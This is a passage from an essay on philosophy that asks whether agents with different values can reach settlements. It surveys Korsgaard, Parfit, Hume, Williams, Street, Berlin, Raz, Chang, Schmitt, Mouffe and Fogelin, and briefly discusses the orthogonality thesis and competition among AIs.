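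Schroeder's *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* (2018) discusses several other readings of Wittgenstein's remark about the lion. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker take it to mean that a lion's way of life is too far from ours for any noises it made to count as speech. Hanjo Glock takes it to mean that if lions had a language of growls and roars, we could never learn it. Philippe de Lara thinks Wittgenstein made the sentence ambiguous on purpose, so that it is true, false or nonsensical depending on how we take it.

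Schroeder rejects all of these. He argues against Baker and Hacker that nobody would express the impossibility of time travel by saying that if you could travel back in time, you wouldn't be able to reach the eighteenth century. Glock's reading conflicts with Wittgenstein's own view, which is close to Davidson's, that we wouldn't call noises a language if we couldn't learn to understand them. Schroeder relies instead on the manuscripts. In an earlier draft, Wittgenstein adds that the lion becomes an enigma to us through a certain kind of behaviour. In another, he follows the remark by saying that even if someone expressed everything "within him", we wouldn't necessarily understand him.

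On Schroeder's reading, we could follow every word Wittgenstein's talking lion said and still not understand him. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the previous male's cubs. If this baffles us, hearing the lion announce that he is about to do it won't help. Wittgenstein says much the same about travellers who master the language of a strange country and still can't understand its people.

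Card's piggies fit this reading well, since the humans could talk to them and still found the killing of Pipo incomprehensible. Learning that the piggies meant to honour him helped because humans already cared about honouring a friend. If the piggies had said they simply liked the sight of a man cut open, the humans would have known the motive but might have been just as horrified.

Understanding someone can mean knowing what they want and believe, or it can mean seeing why anyone would want it. Knowing is usually enough to reach a settlement. A herder who has no idea why a lion kills cubs can still predict which animals it will go after and build a fence. But people who can't see why a stranger would want something may refuse to believe that the stranger really wants it, or may decide that the stranger deserves no agreement at all.

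### Truths that never meet

An interpreter who came across a Babyeater word that seems to mean "good" could decide that the Babyeaters disagree with us about what is good. She could also decide that the word doesn't mean "good", in which case there is no disagreement. Davidson thinks no general principle can force us to decide that the difference is in beliefs rather than concepts.

In *Moral Dispute or Cultural Difference* (2015), the philosopher Carol Rovane writes that in a disagreement, one party affirms what the other denies. Her more radical proposal is that two people in such cases may instead live in different moral worlds, where different moral truths hold. Her book *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Relativism* (2013) argues that the truths of two such worlds stand in no logical relation. They aren't inconsistent, since both sets are true, but they aren't consistent either, because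 nobody could embrace them together.

A villager might live where a family's land and its obligations to the dead organise everyone's life, and where it is true that a son disgraces himself by selling his father's field. A woman in a distant city has her own moral truths, about ambition and keeping one's options open. On Rovane's view, she may recognise that the villager is right about the field without thinking that she has learned anything about how to live or has any reason to revise her own beliefs.

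Rovane doesn't think this can happen in the sciences, because scientific beliefs depend on one another too closely to form separate worlds. She accepts that people everywhere may agree on very general moral statements, such as that killing is usually bad. But she thinks these are too vague to guide anyone until a particular society fills in the details. She advises that when we meet strangers whose morals seem different, we find out whether they share our moral world instead of assuming that they do or don't.

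One difficulty is how the woman in the city could ever recognise the villager's truths. To understand what he means by "disgrace", she has to connect it with things she already has words for, such as shame, promises and fathers. Once she has, it is hard to see how his claims could be logically unrelated to all of hers. A defender of Rovane could reply that understanding a concept is different from being able to live by it.

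Even if Rovane is right, people in separate moral worlds can still share a river. If the city wants to flood the village for a reservoir, the two sides are in conflict, although neither has said anything the other must deny. Arguing about who is right would not help them, but they could still bargain over the height of the dam. Rovane also thinks that anyone who seriously asks how to treat people from another moral world has already recognised them as persons, or ramen in Card's terms.

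### Trading without talking

Peoples who shared no language have reportedly traded without speaking. One group left its goods in an open place, signalled with a drum or a fire, and withdrew. The other group put down what it was willing to pay and also withdrew. The first group then returned and either took the payment, leaving the goods, or withdrew again to wait for a better offer. Cosmas Indicopleustes, a sixth-century traveller, described officials from the African kingdom of Axum trading for gold this way, though historians have doubted some of the old reports of silent trade.

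The traders needed to understand very little about each other. Each side had to see that the other would give up one thing for another, and that leaving an offer untouched meant "not enough". This involved some of Davidson's charity, since each side assumed that the strangers noticed what was in front of them and acted to get what they wanted. But neither side had to know why the other wanted the goods, or what it thought of people who bought them.

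The explorers could try the same thing with the creature that brings fruit. If they put out salt one evening and find two fruits instead of one in its place the next morning, they can try more salt. The exchange might work for years while they argued about whether the creature was a host, a worshipper or a collector. It would also work with the farmer, but only until the day of the feast.

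## Would reasoning bring all agents to shared values?

Unlike silent traders, agents who can talk might find out what the others care about and then argue about it. Some philosophers think that if they argued for long enough, and nobody made a mistake, they would all arrive at the same basic values. This claim is called *convergence*. If it is true, any agent whose values allow no settlement with ours has reasoned badly somewhere, and in principle we could show it where.

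### Korsgaard's argument from having reasons

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who builds on Kant, tried to show that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing other people. She gave the argument in lectures in 1992, published as *The Sources of Normativity*.

1. A human being can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To act on it, rather than just be pushed along by it, she needs a reason.
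2. She decides whether an impulse gives her a reason by asking whether it fits her idea of who she is, such as a mother, a citizen or a Quaker. Korsgaard calls this a *practical identity*.
3. She could give up any one of these identities, but without any she would have no reasons at all. She needs them because she is human, which here means an animal that reflects and needs reasons.
4. If she lets any identity give her reasons, she must therefore value her own humanity, which is the source of them all.
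5. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. Other people's humanity therefore gives her reasons too, and she must value it as well as her own.

In *The Value of Humanity* (2011), Robert Stern raises a doubt about step 3. A loving son knows that with a different upbringing he might not have loved his mother. If someone suggests that he stop visiting her when she is ill and become a ruthless city trader, the reasons for doing so would count only for somebody who had already stopped being a loving son. He can rely on his love for his mother without needing the further thought that he is human to support it.

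Korsgaard also has a simpler argument, which she takes from Kant. In Stern's example, you choose a piece of chocolate cake because you think it is good, and it is good because it is good for you. You must therefore think that you matter. Stern points out that Satan could reason the same way and conclude that his devilish nature is valuable. Stern thinks one version of the argument, in which you have to value yourself as a rational agent, does work, but only if we first accept Korsgaard's view that nothing is valuable independently of the beings who value it.

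Even then, the argument has only reached step 4. An egoist can accept that he matters to himself and that you matter to yourself. Korsgaard raises this objection herself, saying that each of us might have our own reasons and that these might "leave us eternally at odds".

Korsgaard's answer draws on Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was impossible in principle to share. She thinks the same is true of reasons. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. She says you could avoid concluding that you should stop too only if you heard the stranger's words as mere noise, which you can't do with a language you know.

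Stern reports that critics have dismissed this part of the argument more brusquely than any other. John Skorupski replied that we can understand an egoist's reasons, and even admit that they are good reasons for the egoist, without adopting them ourselves. For example, a chess player may see exactly why her opponent should take her queen, but that gives her no reason to let him. The arsonist could likewise understand the forester's plea without gaining a reason to act on it.

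Korsgaard expects only limited agreement with aliens. She thinks alien scientists would share our most general moral concepts, such as "right" and "good", because anyone who investigates the world has to ask what they ought to believe. But in her view these concepts name problems, such as what to do and what to aim for, and aliens may have different problems and solve them differently. For example, two species could both ask what they should do with a planet, and each could decide to fill it with its own young.

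### Parfit's prediction

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them. In *On What Matters* (2011), he predicted that nearly all of us would agree about morality if we knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of anything that distorts our judgement. He needed a prediction like this because he thought that we recognise moral truths by reflecting on them. If people still disagreed after reflecting under these conditions, we would have little reason to trust reflection.

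As part of his case, he argues at length that three rival traditions in ethics, once improved, support the same principles. The argument has these main steps.

1. Followers of Kant should hold that we ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. There are some principles whose acceptance by everyone would make things go best. *Rule consequentialists*, who judge rules by their results, favour these.
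3. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose those principles, and nobody's personal reasons are strong enough to make the choice irrational.
4. No very different principles pass this test, so Kantians and rule consequentialists should follow the same ones.
5. These are also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is the test that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed.

The argument depends heavily on step 3. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one person stranded on a rock or five people stranded on another. Parfit needs it to be true that the person on her own could rationally choose a principle that sends the boat to the five. He thinks she could, although she could also rationally choose to be saved. But if a person's reasons depend on what she wants, and she doesn't care about the five, it is hard to see what reason she has to drown for them.

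The three traditions would still disagree about why the principles are right. Marius Baumann argues in *Underdetermination in Normative Ethics* that we should treat Parfit's result as a case of *underdetermination*, in which several theories fit the same verdicts. That is awkward for Parfit, who wanted to defend moral truth, but it hardly matters for peace, because neighbours who agree about what to do can live with different accounts of why.

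Nobody can test Parfit's prediction directly, because nobody has ever been in ideal conditions. The conditions also let its defenders say of anyone who still disagrees that something is distorting her judgement, or that she doesn't mean what she seems to mean. Mark Schroeder (2016), in *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, complains that Parfit did something like this to him. Schroeder had admitted that some apparent counterexamples to his view had intuitive force, and had tried to explain that force away. Parfit took this as a sign that Schroeder "does not really accept his own view".

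### Reasons that depend on what you want

David Hume made the classic case against convergence in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason deals only with what is true or false. A desire doesn't represent the world as being a certain way, so it can't be true or false, or contrary to reason. Reasoning can change a desire only by correcting a belief behind it. If you want to drink from a well, you can learn by reasoning that the well is dry or that you need a longer rope. But Hume thought someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger without reasoning badly.

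If Hume was right, two agents could correct all their mistakes and still want opposite things. Parfit agreed that reason deals with truths, but thought some of those truths are about what is worth wanting.

Bernard Williams developed Hume's idea in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). His example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. On his account, you have a reason to do something only if you could come to want to do it by reasoning soundly from your existing motives, which include loyalties and habits of feeling as well as desires. He calls these *internal reasons*. An *external reason* would apply to you even if no such reasoning could lead you to it. Williams doubts that there are any, because a reason has to be able to explain why someone acts.

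In a later essay, Williams imagined a man who treats his wife badly and cares about nothing that would lead him to stop. We can call him selfish or brutal and say it would be better if he were kinder. But Williams thought we can't truthfully add that he has a reason to be kinder.

Korsgaard had already answered this line of thought in 1986. She argued that even if all reasons are internal, everyone might still have the same reasons, depending on what sound reasoning can do. If reason alone can lead people to care about others, it can do so from any starting point, and the cruel husband hasn't reasoned far enough. Williams's definition doesn't settle whether he has missed something.

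In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman imagined intelligent beings from space who have no concern for human life or happiness, so the fact that an action would hurt us gives them no reason to avoid it. We would resist them and think of them as terrible enemies. But Harman thought it would be odd to say that they *ought* not to attack us, because he held that this kind of "ought" applies only between parties who share an understanding about how to behave.

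Harman thought people reach such understandings by a sort of unspoken bargaining. He used this to explain why most of us think that harming people is much worse than failing to help them. Everyone benefits if nobody harms anybody, but the rich and strong would benefit less from a duty to help, since they would do most of the helping. The compromise is a strict rule against harm and a weaker one about help. If Harman was right, his aliens could presumably come to share a morality with us without caring about us, as long as they had something to gain from an arrangement.

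### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, an imagined version of the Roman emperor who makes no errors of fact or logic. He values torturing people above everything else, and would still do so however long he reflected. Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, so she accepts that this Caligula has good reason to torture people, and that the rest of us have good reason to stop him. She also thinks he would have to be so unlike a human being that our reactions to real tyrants are a poor guide to his case.

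If Korsgaard's argument works, this Caligula is impossible, because a coherent agent who valued his own humanity would have to value his victims' humanity too. Street and Korsgaard therefore disagree mainly about whether step 5 follows from step 4.

Parfit could allow that Caligula is coherent. Street's title refers to one of Parfit's examples, a man who minds pain as much as anyone does, except that he doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, though he knows how much the agony will hurt. Parfit thought this was irrational even though it involves no false belief or contradiction. Someone could also consistently expect the future to be unlike the past, whatever happened to him, but he would be ignoring his evidence. Parfit thought that Caligula ignores a reason in much the same way, since his victims' suffering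 counts against torturing them whether he cares or not.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a complication that Street had raised. If the man's feelings changed at midnight, so that he dreaded the pain once Tuesday came, his Monday and Tuesday selves would in effect be in conflict. His Monday self would arrange the agonising operation for Tuesday, and it would be too late for his Tuesday self to bargain when he woke up.

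Parfit's comparison between wanting and believing persuades only those who already think there are facts about what is worth wanting. Street argues separately against such facts. Evolution shaped our values, and Darwin remarked that if humans had been raised like hive bees, sisters would probably think it their sacred duty to kill their brothers. If moral truths had no influence on this process, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to them.

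Richard Chappell, who defends a view like Parfit's, replies in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) that there are two ways to explain why our moral beliefs might be reliable. One uses some of those beliefs to explain why the others are reliable. A realist might say that evolution made us hate pain, and that pain really is bad. The other, which Street wants, follows from what moral truth is, and Chappell thinks realists don't owe her that explanation. But a thoughtful bee could use the first kind of explanation to show why bees were right about brothers, and neither species would have given the other any reason to change its mind.

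Parfit's prediction concerns people like us, so an imaginary Caligula doesn't refute it, and it is little guide to agents with a different history. Parfit also thought that if there were no objective truths of this kind, nothing would matter, and he criticised many philosophers who disagreed. Street and several others answered him in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016).

### Does intelligence favour some goals?

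In 2012, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who works on the future of AI, proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might understand human morality better than we do and use that knowledge only to make more paperclips.

"Intelligence" here means skill at finding ways to achieve one's goals, so Korsgaard and Parfit could accept that such a machine is possible and still say that it isn't fully rational. The thesis has a weak form, in which some possible design would pursue paperclips intelligently, and a strong form, in which that design needn't be any more complicated or contorted than the goal requires. Neither form is a claim about how common such agents would be.

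An online debate in 2026 was largely about this last point. One essayist argued that agents who have to compete would not keep narrow goals for long, because those that valued intelligence itself and kept their options open would beat those that didn't. Critics replied that the thesis is about which minds are possible, and that nobody had denied that competition makes some goals more likely than others. Another commenter asked what would happen if one agent eliminated all its competitors. The essayist answered that even a sole ruler has to manage its territory and cope with surprises, and gave the example of the British Empire, which dominated its world and then broke up. But the British Empire always had rivals, so it is weak evidence of what an agent without any would do. The essayist also did not guarantee that the winners would be compatible with humans.

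Beren Millidge (2025) was more hopeful in a December talk about a world with many competing AIs. He argued that competition produced human kindness, honour and justice, because a group whose members cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. Anger and envy helped too, by making people punish cheats. Other social animals also show friendship and affection, so he thinks a society of AIs might develop similar values for the same reasons.

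He expects this only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, ways to prevent cheating, memories of past dealings and good communication. Their computing power also has to be limited. Humans follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because we can't work out exactly when stealing would benefit us. An agent that could work this out every time might cooperate for centuries without valuing cooperation.

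Millidge isn't sure that AIs would meet these conditions. One AI might become stronger than all the others combined. Or each might care about a single thing, like Tomasik's makers of paperclips and staples, and have little to trade.

At best, this kind of competition would produce agents that are good at reaching settlements, which doesn't require them to share their ultimate aims. Millidge himself uses plankton to show that fierce competition doesn't make everything alike, since plankton live in much the same water and still come in a huge variety of kinds. Feelings that evolved to hold a group together also may not extend to outsiders who can neither help nor retaliate. And Millidge assumes that the agents' goals aren't completely opposed, so his argument can't show that competition would eliminate agents with completely opposed goals.

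### When nearly the same values aren't close enough

Reasoning might bring agents' values close together without making them identical. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ideas, either of which could be true without the other. One is that values are *fragile*, meaning that slightly different values lead to very different worlds once powerful agents pursue them to the limit. The other is that agents who start with slightly different values still endorse different values after reflection.

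| | Values are fragile | Values are not fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **Reflection converges** | Agents who finish reflecting agree, but one who stops just short may build a world the others find almost worthless | Similar agents end up with little to fight about |
| **Reflection doesn't converge** | Each agent finds the other's ideal world almost worthless | The agents disagree, but each can live fairly happily in the other's ideal world |

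Carlsmith suspects that fragility usually depends on extreme pursuit of a goal. An AI with a slightly faulty idea of helpfulness might behave almost exactly like a helpful one in ordinary circumstances. The paperclip example can mislead because paperclips are very different from what humans value.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives an example of values that agree today but could diverge as technology advances. Some people think a good life consists of pleasure, and others think it consists of getting what you want. Today both want people to be healthy. With far more advanced technology, the first view might favour unbroken bliss in which people hardly want anything, which would be a poor life according to the second. The paper compares this to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. If their paths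 differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

For the same reason, Forethought doesn't treat today's moral agreement as good evidence of convergence. Most people have done very little moral reflection, so their views have had little chance to diverge. Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

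Forethought also argues that widespread convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care. And if learning a moral truth automatically made people care about it, those who liked their lives as they were might avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, the right answer for each person depends on how that person would choose to reflect, and people can choose differently. Even two people who wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible would have to agree on exactly which experiences are the most pleasant and what sort of brain should have them.

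The argument is about whether nearly everyone would come to want almost exactly the best future, which is a demanding standard. Rougher agreement could be much more likely, and could be enough to prevent most wars.

### Trade and institutions instead of agreement

Forethought then asks whether groups that don't come to agree on values could trade instead. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each would get nearly everything it wanted without having to persuade the other. Groups might also share the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise.

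Such trades would barely help the two worshippers with different gods, and they may never happen if a few people hold all the power or a majority bans something only a minority values. But Forethought is asking how to reach a nearly ideal future, and peace requires much less than that.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that we should aim for agreement at all. In *Societal and technological progress*, which is about how AI should behave among people with different values, they argue that much thinking about AI safety depends on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which we can replace with another to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They propose to drop the convergence axiom and treat disagreement as permanent.

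In their view, practical arrangements such as traffic laws, property rights, courts and habits of compromise hold diverse societies together. People needn't approve of a rule for it to work. A man may obey a court ruling he hates because he thinks the judge had the right to make it, because the police would enforce it, because he benefits from having courts, or just because he is used to obeying.

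Leibo and colleagues extend their doubt to factual questions, arguing that standards of evidence also vary between cultures. Korsgaard objects to views like this in her lectures, saying that any argument for relativism has to bring back something universal at another level, as when someone argues that all human beings need the traditions of a particular community. The claim that institutions keep the peace among people who disagree also seems to be about human beings everywhere. Leibo and colleagues could answer that they have chosen a useful starting point and needn't prove it true for everyone.

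Their examples show that humans can live together without shared values, which is strong evidence that convergence isn't necessary. They are weaker evidence about agents very different from humans, because courts work on people who have something to gain from the system or something to lose by defying it. The arsonist would obey a court only as long as disobeying it would mean burning less forest.

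### Agreement that leads to a fight

Even if reasoning led all agents to the same values, they could still conflict. Suppose two parents each have a dying child, and there is only one dose of medicine. After long reflection, both conclude that parents should put their own children first. Each thinks the other is right to try to get the dose. If neither cares about anything else, their preferences are strictly opposed, like those of Francis and Charles, even though they agree on the principle.

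The parents' conflict would disappear if they agreed on how to rank the outcomes, for example that the younger child should have the medicine. But most moral theories allow parents some favouritism, and Parfit's best principles might well do the same. If so, everyone could accept those principles and still compete.

Forethought points out that even a society in which nearly everyone held the same moral view might fail to bring about what they all wanted, if competition between them determined what happened.

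### What each view implies about varelse

The philosophers in this debate disagree mostly about whether a varelse, in the later sense, would be making a mistake, which is a different question from whether one could exist.

| View | Would an agent whose values allow no settlement with ours be making a mistake? |
|---|---|
| Korsgaard | Yes, if its values leave no place for our humanity: it hasn't seen what its own reasons commit it to |
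| Parfit | Yes, if it ignores reasons that apply to everyone, such as the badness of suffering |
| Hume | Not if its beliefs are true and it chooses effective means |
| Williams | Only if sound reasoning from its own motives would lead it to change |
| Harman | We could call it an enemy, but "it ought not to do that" wouldn't apply unless it shared an understanding with us |
| Street | Not if its values are coherent by its own standards |

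Korsgaard comes closest to ruling such agents out, but only among those who reflect thoroughly and act on the result. She accepts that reflection has authority over us but not always power, since people often fail to do what they have decided they should. An agent could therefore make the mistake she describes and never correct it.

The difference matters most to someone deciding whether to keep arguing. If Korsgaard is right, an opponent who acts for reasons already has the premises it needs to change its mind, so continuing to argue might work. If Parfit is right, there is a truth to point to, but the opponent may be unable to see it, or may see it and carry on. Argument can correct what Street's Caligula believes about the world, but it can't change his love of torture, so we would have to restrain him or find something he would accept instead.

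## Why do some philosophers hold that human value conflicts cannot be resolved?

Caligula is an imaginary case, but some philosophers have argued that real people would go on disagreeing about how to live even if they all reasoned well. Isaiah Berlin attributed this disagreement to values themselves, Carl Schmitt to politics, and Robert Fogelin to what argument requires. Stuart Hampshire also thought such conflict was permanent, but believed people could share a way of dealing with it.

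### Goods that cannot all exist together

Berlin (1969), a historian of ideas at Oxford, argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that no future society could bring all good ends into harmony. He thought his subject existed only because people disagree about what to live for. Where people agree on ends, he wrote, the only questions left are about means, and those are technical.

1. People value many things for their own sake, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy, and these are not all forms of one supreme good.
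2. Some of them clash. A judge who gives a thief the full sentence he deserves shows him no mercy, and a judge who lets him off doesn't do full justice.
3. Greater wealth or better planning wouldn't end every clash, because some of them come from what the values are.
4. No common measure tells us how much mercy makes up for a given loss of justice.
5. Even the best choice may therefore involve a loss that nothing makes good.

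In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin calls it "a conceptual truth" that some great goods cannot exist together. Bernard Williams, in *Conflicts of values*, credits Berlin with showing that we can't conceive of ending all such conflicts without losing something of value in the process.

Whole ways of life can clash like this too. Reason's *Conflict of Visions* reports that Berlin found the idea that each civilisation has its own morality in two eighteenth-century writers, Vico and Herder. Berlin also drew on Machiavelli, who admired the pride and ruthlessness that had made the Roman republic strong, whereas Christians admire humility and forgiveness. Nobody can live both lives fully, and Berlin didn't think either was a mistaken attempt at the other.

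Berlin was inconsistent about his grounds for claiming that values clash. In the closing part of his lecture on liberty, reprinted as *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, he argues that ordinary experience gives us no reason to suppose that all good things are compatible. This is weaker than claiming that values clash as a conceptual truth, because later experience might be different.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked the stronger claim. He suggested that liberty and equality might not conflict if we understood them properly. If liberty means freedom to do whatever you like while respecting other people's rights, a law against murder takes away none of it, and neither does a fair tax. Berlin's defenders can answer that the taxpayer still has less freedom to spend his money, whether or not we call that liberty.

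If Berlin is right, no society can have everything worth having, but people could still agree on what to give up. Everyone in a courtroom might think that justice and mercy conflict and that mercy matters more in this case. Berlin's argument implies disagreement only with the further premise that people will choose differently when values clash. History supports that premise, but his reasoning about values doesn't prove it.

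### Does a settlement need a common scale?

Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, gave step 4 a more exact form in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose you could have a good career as a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better career. But you might still think neither was better, even with the higher salary. Raz calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they aren't equally good. He thinks reason then leaves the choice open.

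The philosopher Ruth Chang replied in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options may still be comparable. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was certainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary bad sculptor. Chang then imagines a long line of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each very slightly more creative than the last. She thinks that if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor, such a small improvement can't make him incomparable with the next, so he must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Yet Mozart seems neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less, nor exactly equally creative. Chang concludes that the two are related in a fourth way, which she calls being *on a par*.

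Chang's argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, yet if you keep removing grains, no heap is left. The small steps along Chang's line of sculptors may mislead us in the same way. The philosopher John Broome thinks that many of these cases are vague, so that there is no definite answer to which option is better.

A settlement hardly depends on who is right. Each side only has to prefer the deal to the conflict by its own standards. Nobody has to weigh one side's values against the other's, just as nobody had to compare Ana's 7 for half the lake with Bo's.

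The harder case is a party that can't compare its own values. Suppose a town values both its old trees and its jobs, and a railway company wants to build through the wood. If the two sides go to court, the town knows it will end up with 40 trees and 200 jobs. The company would accept any of three deals.

| Deal | Trees | Jobs | Is it better than court if the town can't trade trees against jobs at all? | Is it better if the town thinks a tree is worth somewhere between 1 and 5 jobs? |
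|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 250 | yes | yes |
| B | 90 | 160 | no answer | yes |
| C | 90 | 100 | no answer | no answer |

Deal A gives the town more jobs and more trees, so the town can prefer it without weighing one against the other. Deal B saves 50 trees but loses 40 jobs. Even if a tree is worth only one job, the town gains the equivalent of 10 jobs, so a rough exchange rate is enough. Deal C saves the same 50 trees but loses 100 jobs. The town loses the equivalent of 50 jobs if a tree is worth one job, and gains the equivalent of 150 if a tree is worth five.

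The town's uncertainty therefore reduces the number of deals that it definitely prefers over going to court, but it doesn't make the town prefer court. If deal C and the court case are on a par, the town can accept deal C without making a mistake.

Refusing to compare values is a bigger obstacle than being unable to compare them. Raz pointed out that someone who would put a price on a friendship doesn't understand what friendship is. A town that felt this way about its trees might reject deal B as an insult but would still have no objection to deal A.

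### Schmitt's enemy

Carl Schmitt, a German constitutional lawyer, argued that nobody can remove deadly conflict from politics. He published the first version of *The Concept of the Political* in 1927 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Carl Schmitt*).

1. Morality distinguishes good from evil, and aesthetics distinguishes beautiful from ugly. The distinction that belongs to politics is between friend and enemy.
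2. The enemy is a public one, a group that confronts another group. You may have no personal quarrel with any of its members.
3. Any difference between groups, whether over religion, class or language, becomes political once it is strong enough that they might kill each other over it.
4. Only the groups themselves can judge whether the other threatens their way of life.
5. In the extreme case, therefore, no general rule and no neutral judge can settle the conflict.

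*Carl Schmitt on Political Power* includes a passage that describes the enemy as "existentially something different and alien". According to the same passage, the enemy needn't be evil or ugly, and doing business with him may even be profitable. So despite the resemblance, he isn't a varelse, because a varelse's values would rule out every deal.

Schmitt's enemy is closer to the varelse of Card's character Demosthenes, who thought that whether a creature is varelse depends on who is judging it. Rae (2016), in *The real enmity of Carl Schmitt's concept of the political*, finds that Schmitt bases enmity on a perceived threat and distinguishes classical, real and absolute enemies. Classical enemies are states that recognise each other and fight by rules, so they can make peace. A real enemy is, for instance, an invader whom a guerrilla wants to drive out of his country. Only the absolute enemy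 is someone to annihilate. Schmitt blamed absolute enmity partly on people who claim to fight for all humanity, because they imply that their opponents aren't human.

He didn't apply that warning to his own side. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933, publicly defended Hitler's murders of political opponents in 1934, and organised a conference against Jewish influence on German law in 1936. His allegiance shows the danger of step 4, though it doesn't refute his argument. If only the group can judge whether it faces a threat, nobody outside the group can correct a mistaken judgment. The Nazis treated German Jews as an enemy even though German Jews threatened nobody's existence.

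Step 5 also proves less than it seems to, because the lack of a judge doesn't determine whether two groups' aims are compatible. Fearon's states have no judge above them either, and there can still be a treaty that both prefer to war.

### Mouffe's adversaries

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe accepts Schmitt's claim that antagonism is permanent, but she thinks democracies can make it less deadly. In *Agonistics* (Mouffe, 2013), she uses "the political" for the antagonism that is always possible between human groups, and "politics" for the practices and institutions that people use to live together despite it.

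According to P2P Foundation's *Chantal Mouffe on Deliberative Democracy and Agonistic Pluralism*, these practices should lead each side to see the other as an *adversary*, a legitimate opponent, instead of an enemy to destroy. For example, two parties that loathe each other's plans for the country can fight hard in an election, but the loser still leaves office and the winner lets it prepare for the next election.

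The adversaries Mouffe describes can do this because they share a commitment to principles such as equality, though they interpret those principles differently. According to Electra's *agonistic democracy and populism*, people who reject the basis of pluralist democracy can't take part in this kind of contest, and they still count as enemies.

Her proposal therefore helps least where the two sides have least in common. But sides she would call enemies rather than adversaries may still be able to settle. A movement that despised elections might still agree to a ceasefire, or to stay within its own territory.

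### When argument has nothing to stand on

*The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005), a paper on teaching logic first published in 1985, raises a different doubt. It describes an ordinary quarrel about shopping. A man takes a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last, but his companion wants to go to the grocer's last so that the ice cream won't melt. They can argue about this because they share a great deal that neither mentions, including knowledge of the town's layout and a dislike of rotten fish.

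1. Argument works by appealing to beliefs and preferences that both sides already share, and to shared ways of settling disputes. People who disagree about a baseball statistic can look it up in the record book.
2. Even accusations depend on common ground. To call someone pig-headed is to say that he is ignoring reasons he would accept if he had less at stake.
3. Some disputes come from a clash between the principles that people use to judge everything else. Fogelin calls these *deep disagreements*.
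4. The two sides can state these principles openly, but that doesn't help, because each principle belongs to a whole system of beliefs and habits that support one another.
5. In such cases, there is no rational way to resolve the dispute.

Fogelin applies this to racial quotas in hiring and education. Opponents say quotas are unfair because they help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters answer that the white majority wronged black people as a group and owes them a remedy as a group. Even if both sides agreed on every historical fact and statistic, they would still disagree about whether groups, as well as individuals, can have moral claims, and he sees no way to decide that.

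He takes the idea from Wittgenstein, who imagined people consulting an oracle instead of a physicist. Wittgenstein wrote that we could give them reasons, but that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", and he gave missionaries as an example.

Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, notes that some people read Fogelin as saying that basic principles are by nature closed to argument, while others read him as saying that the parties to a disagreement happen to lack common ground. The second claim is more modest, since people can sometimes acquire common ground.

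Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, thinks people can argue without sharing any beliefs about the topic, as long as they understand each other's words and follow certain procedures. They need to let each other speak, be sincere, work out where they really differ, and examine any belief that the other challenges. Even a record book consulted by two baseball fans is open to question, because one of them may have found mistakes in other books by the same publisher. Phillips also objects that Fogelin judges argument too soon, because a deep belief may take a long time to change.

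Phillips's procedures include responding rationally to evidence, but people in the deepest disagreements differ about what counts as evidence. Someone who trusts an oracle could listen politely, speak sincerely and examine every challenge by consulting the oracle. She shows that many disagreements are shallower than they look, but some may still be deep in Fogelin's sense.

Some people do abandon a whole outlook after talking to opponents. Almagro (2024), in *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, mentions Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church, and Derek Black, who gave up white nationalism, both after long discussions with friends who disagreed with them. Almagro counts these as deep disagreements that reasons resolved. Fogelin could answer that the friendships changed their minds, which would make these cases of persuasion. It would be hard to separate the effect of the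 friendships from the effect of the reasons.

### Is political hostility a sign of deep disagreement?

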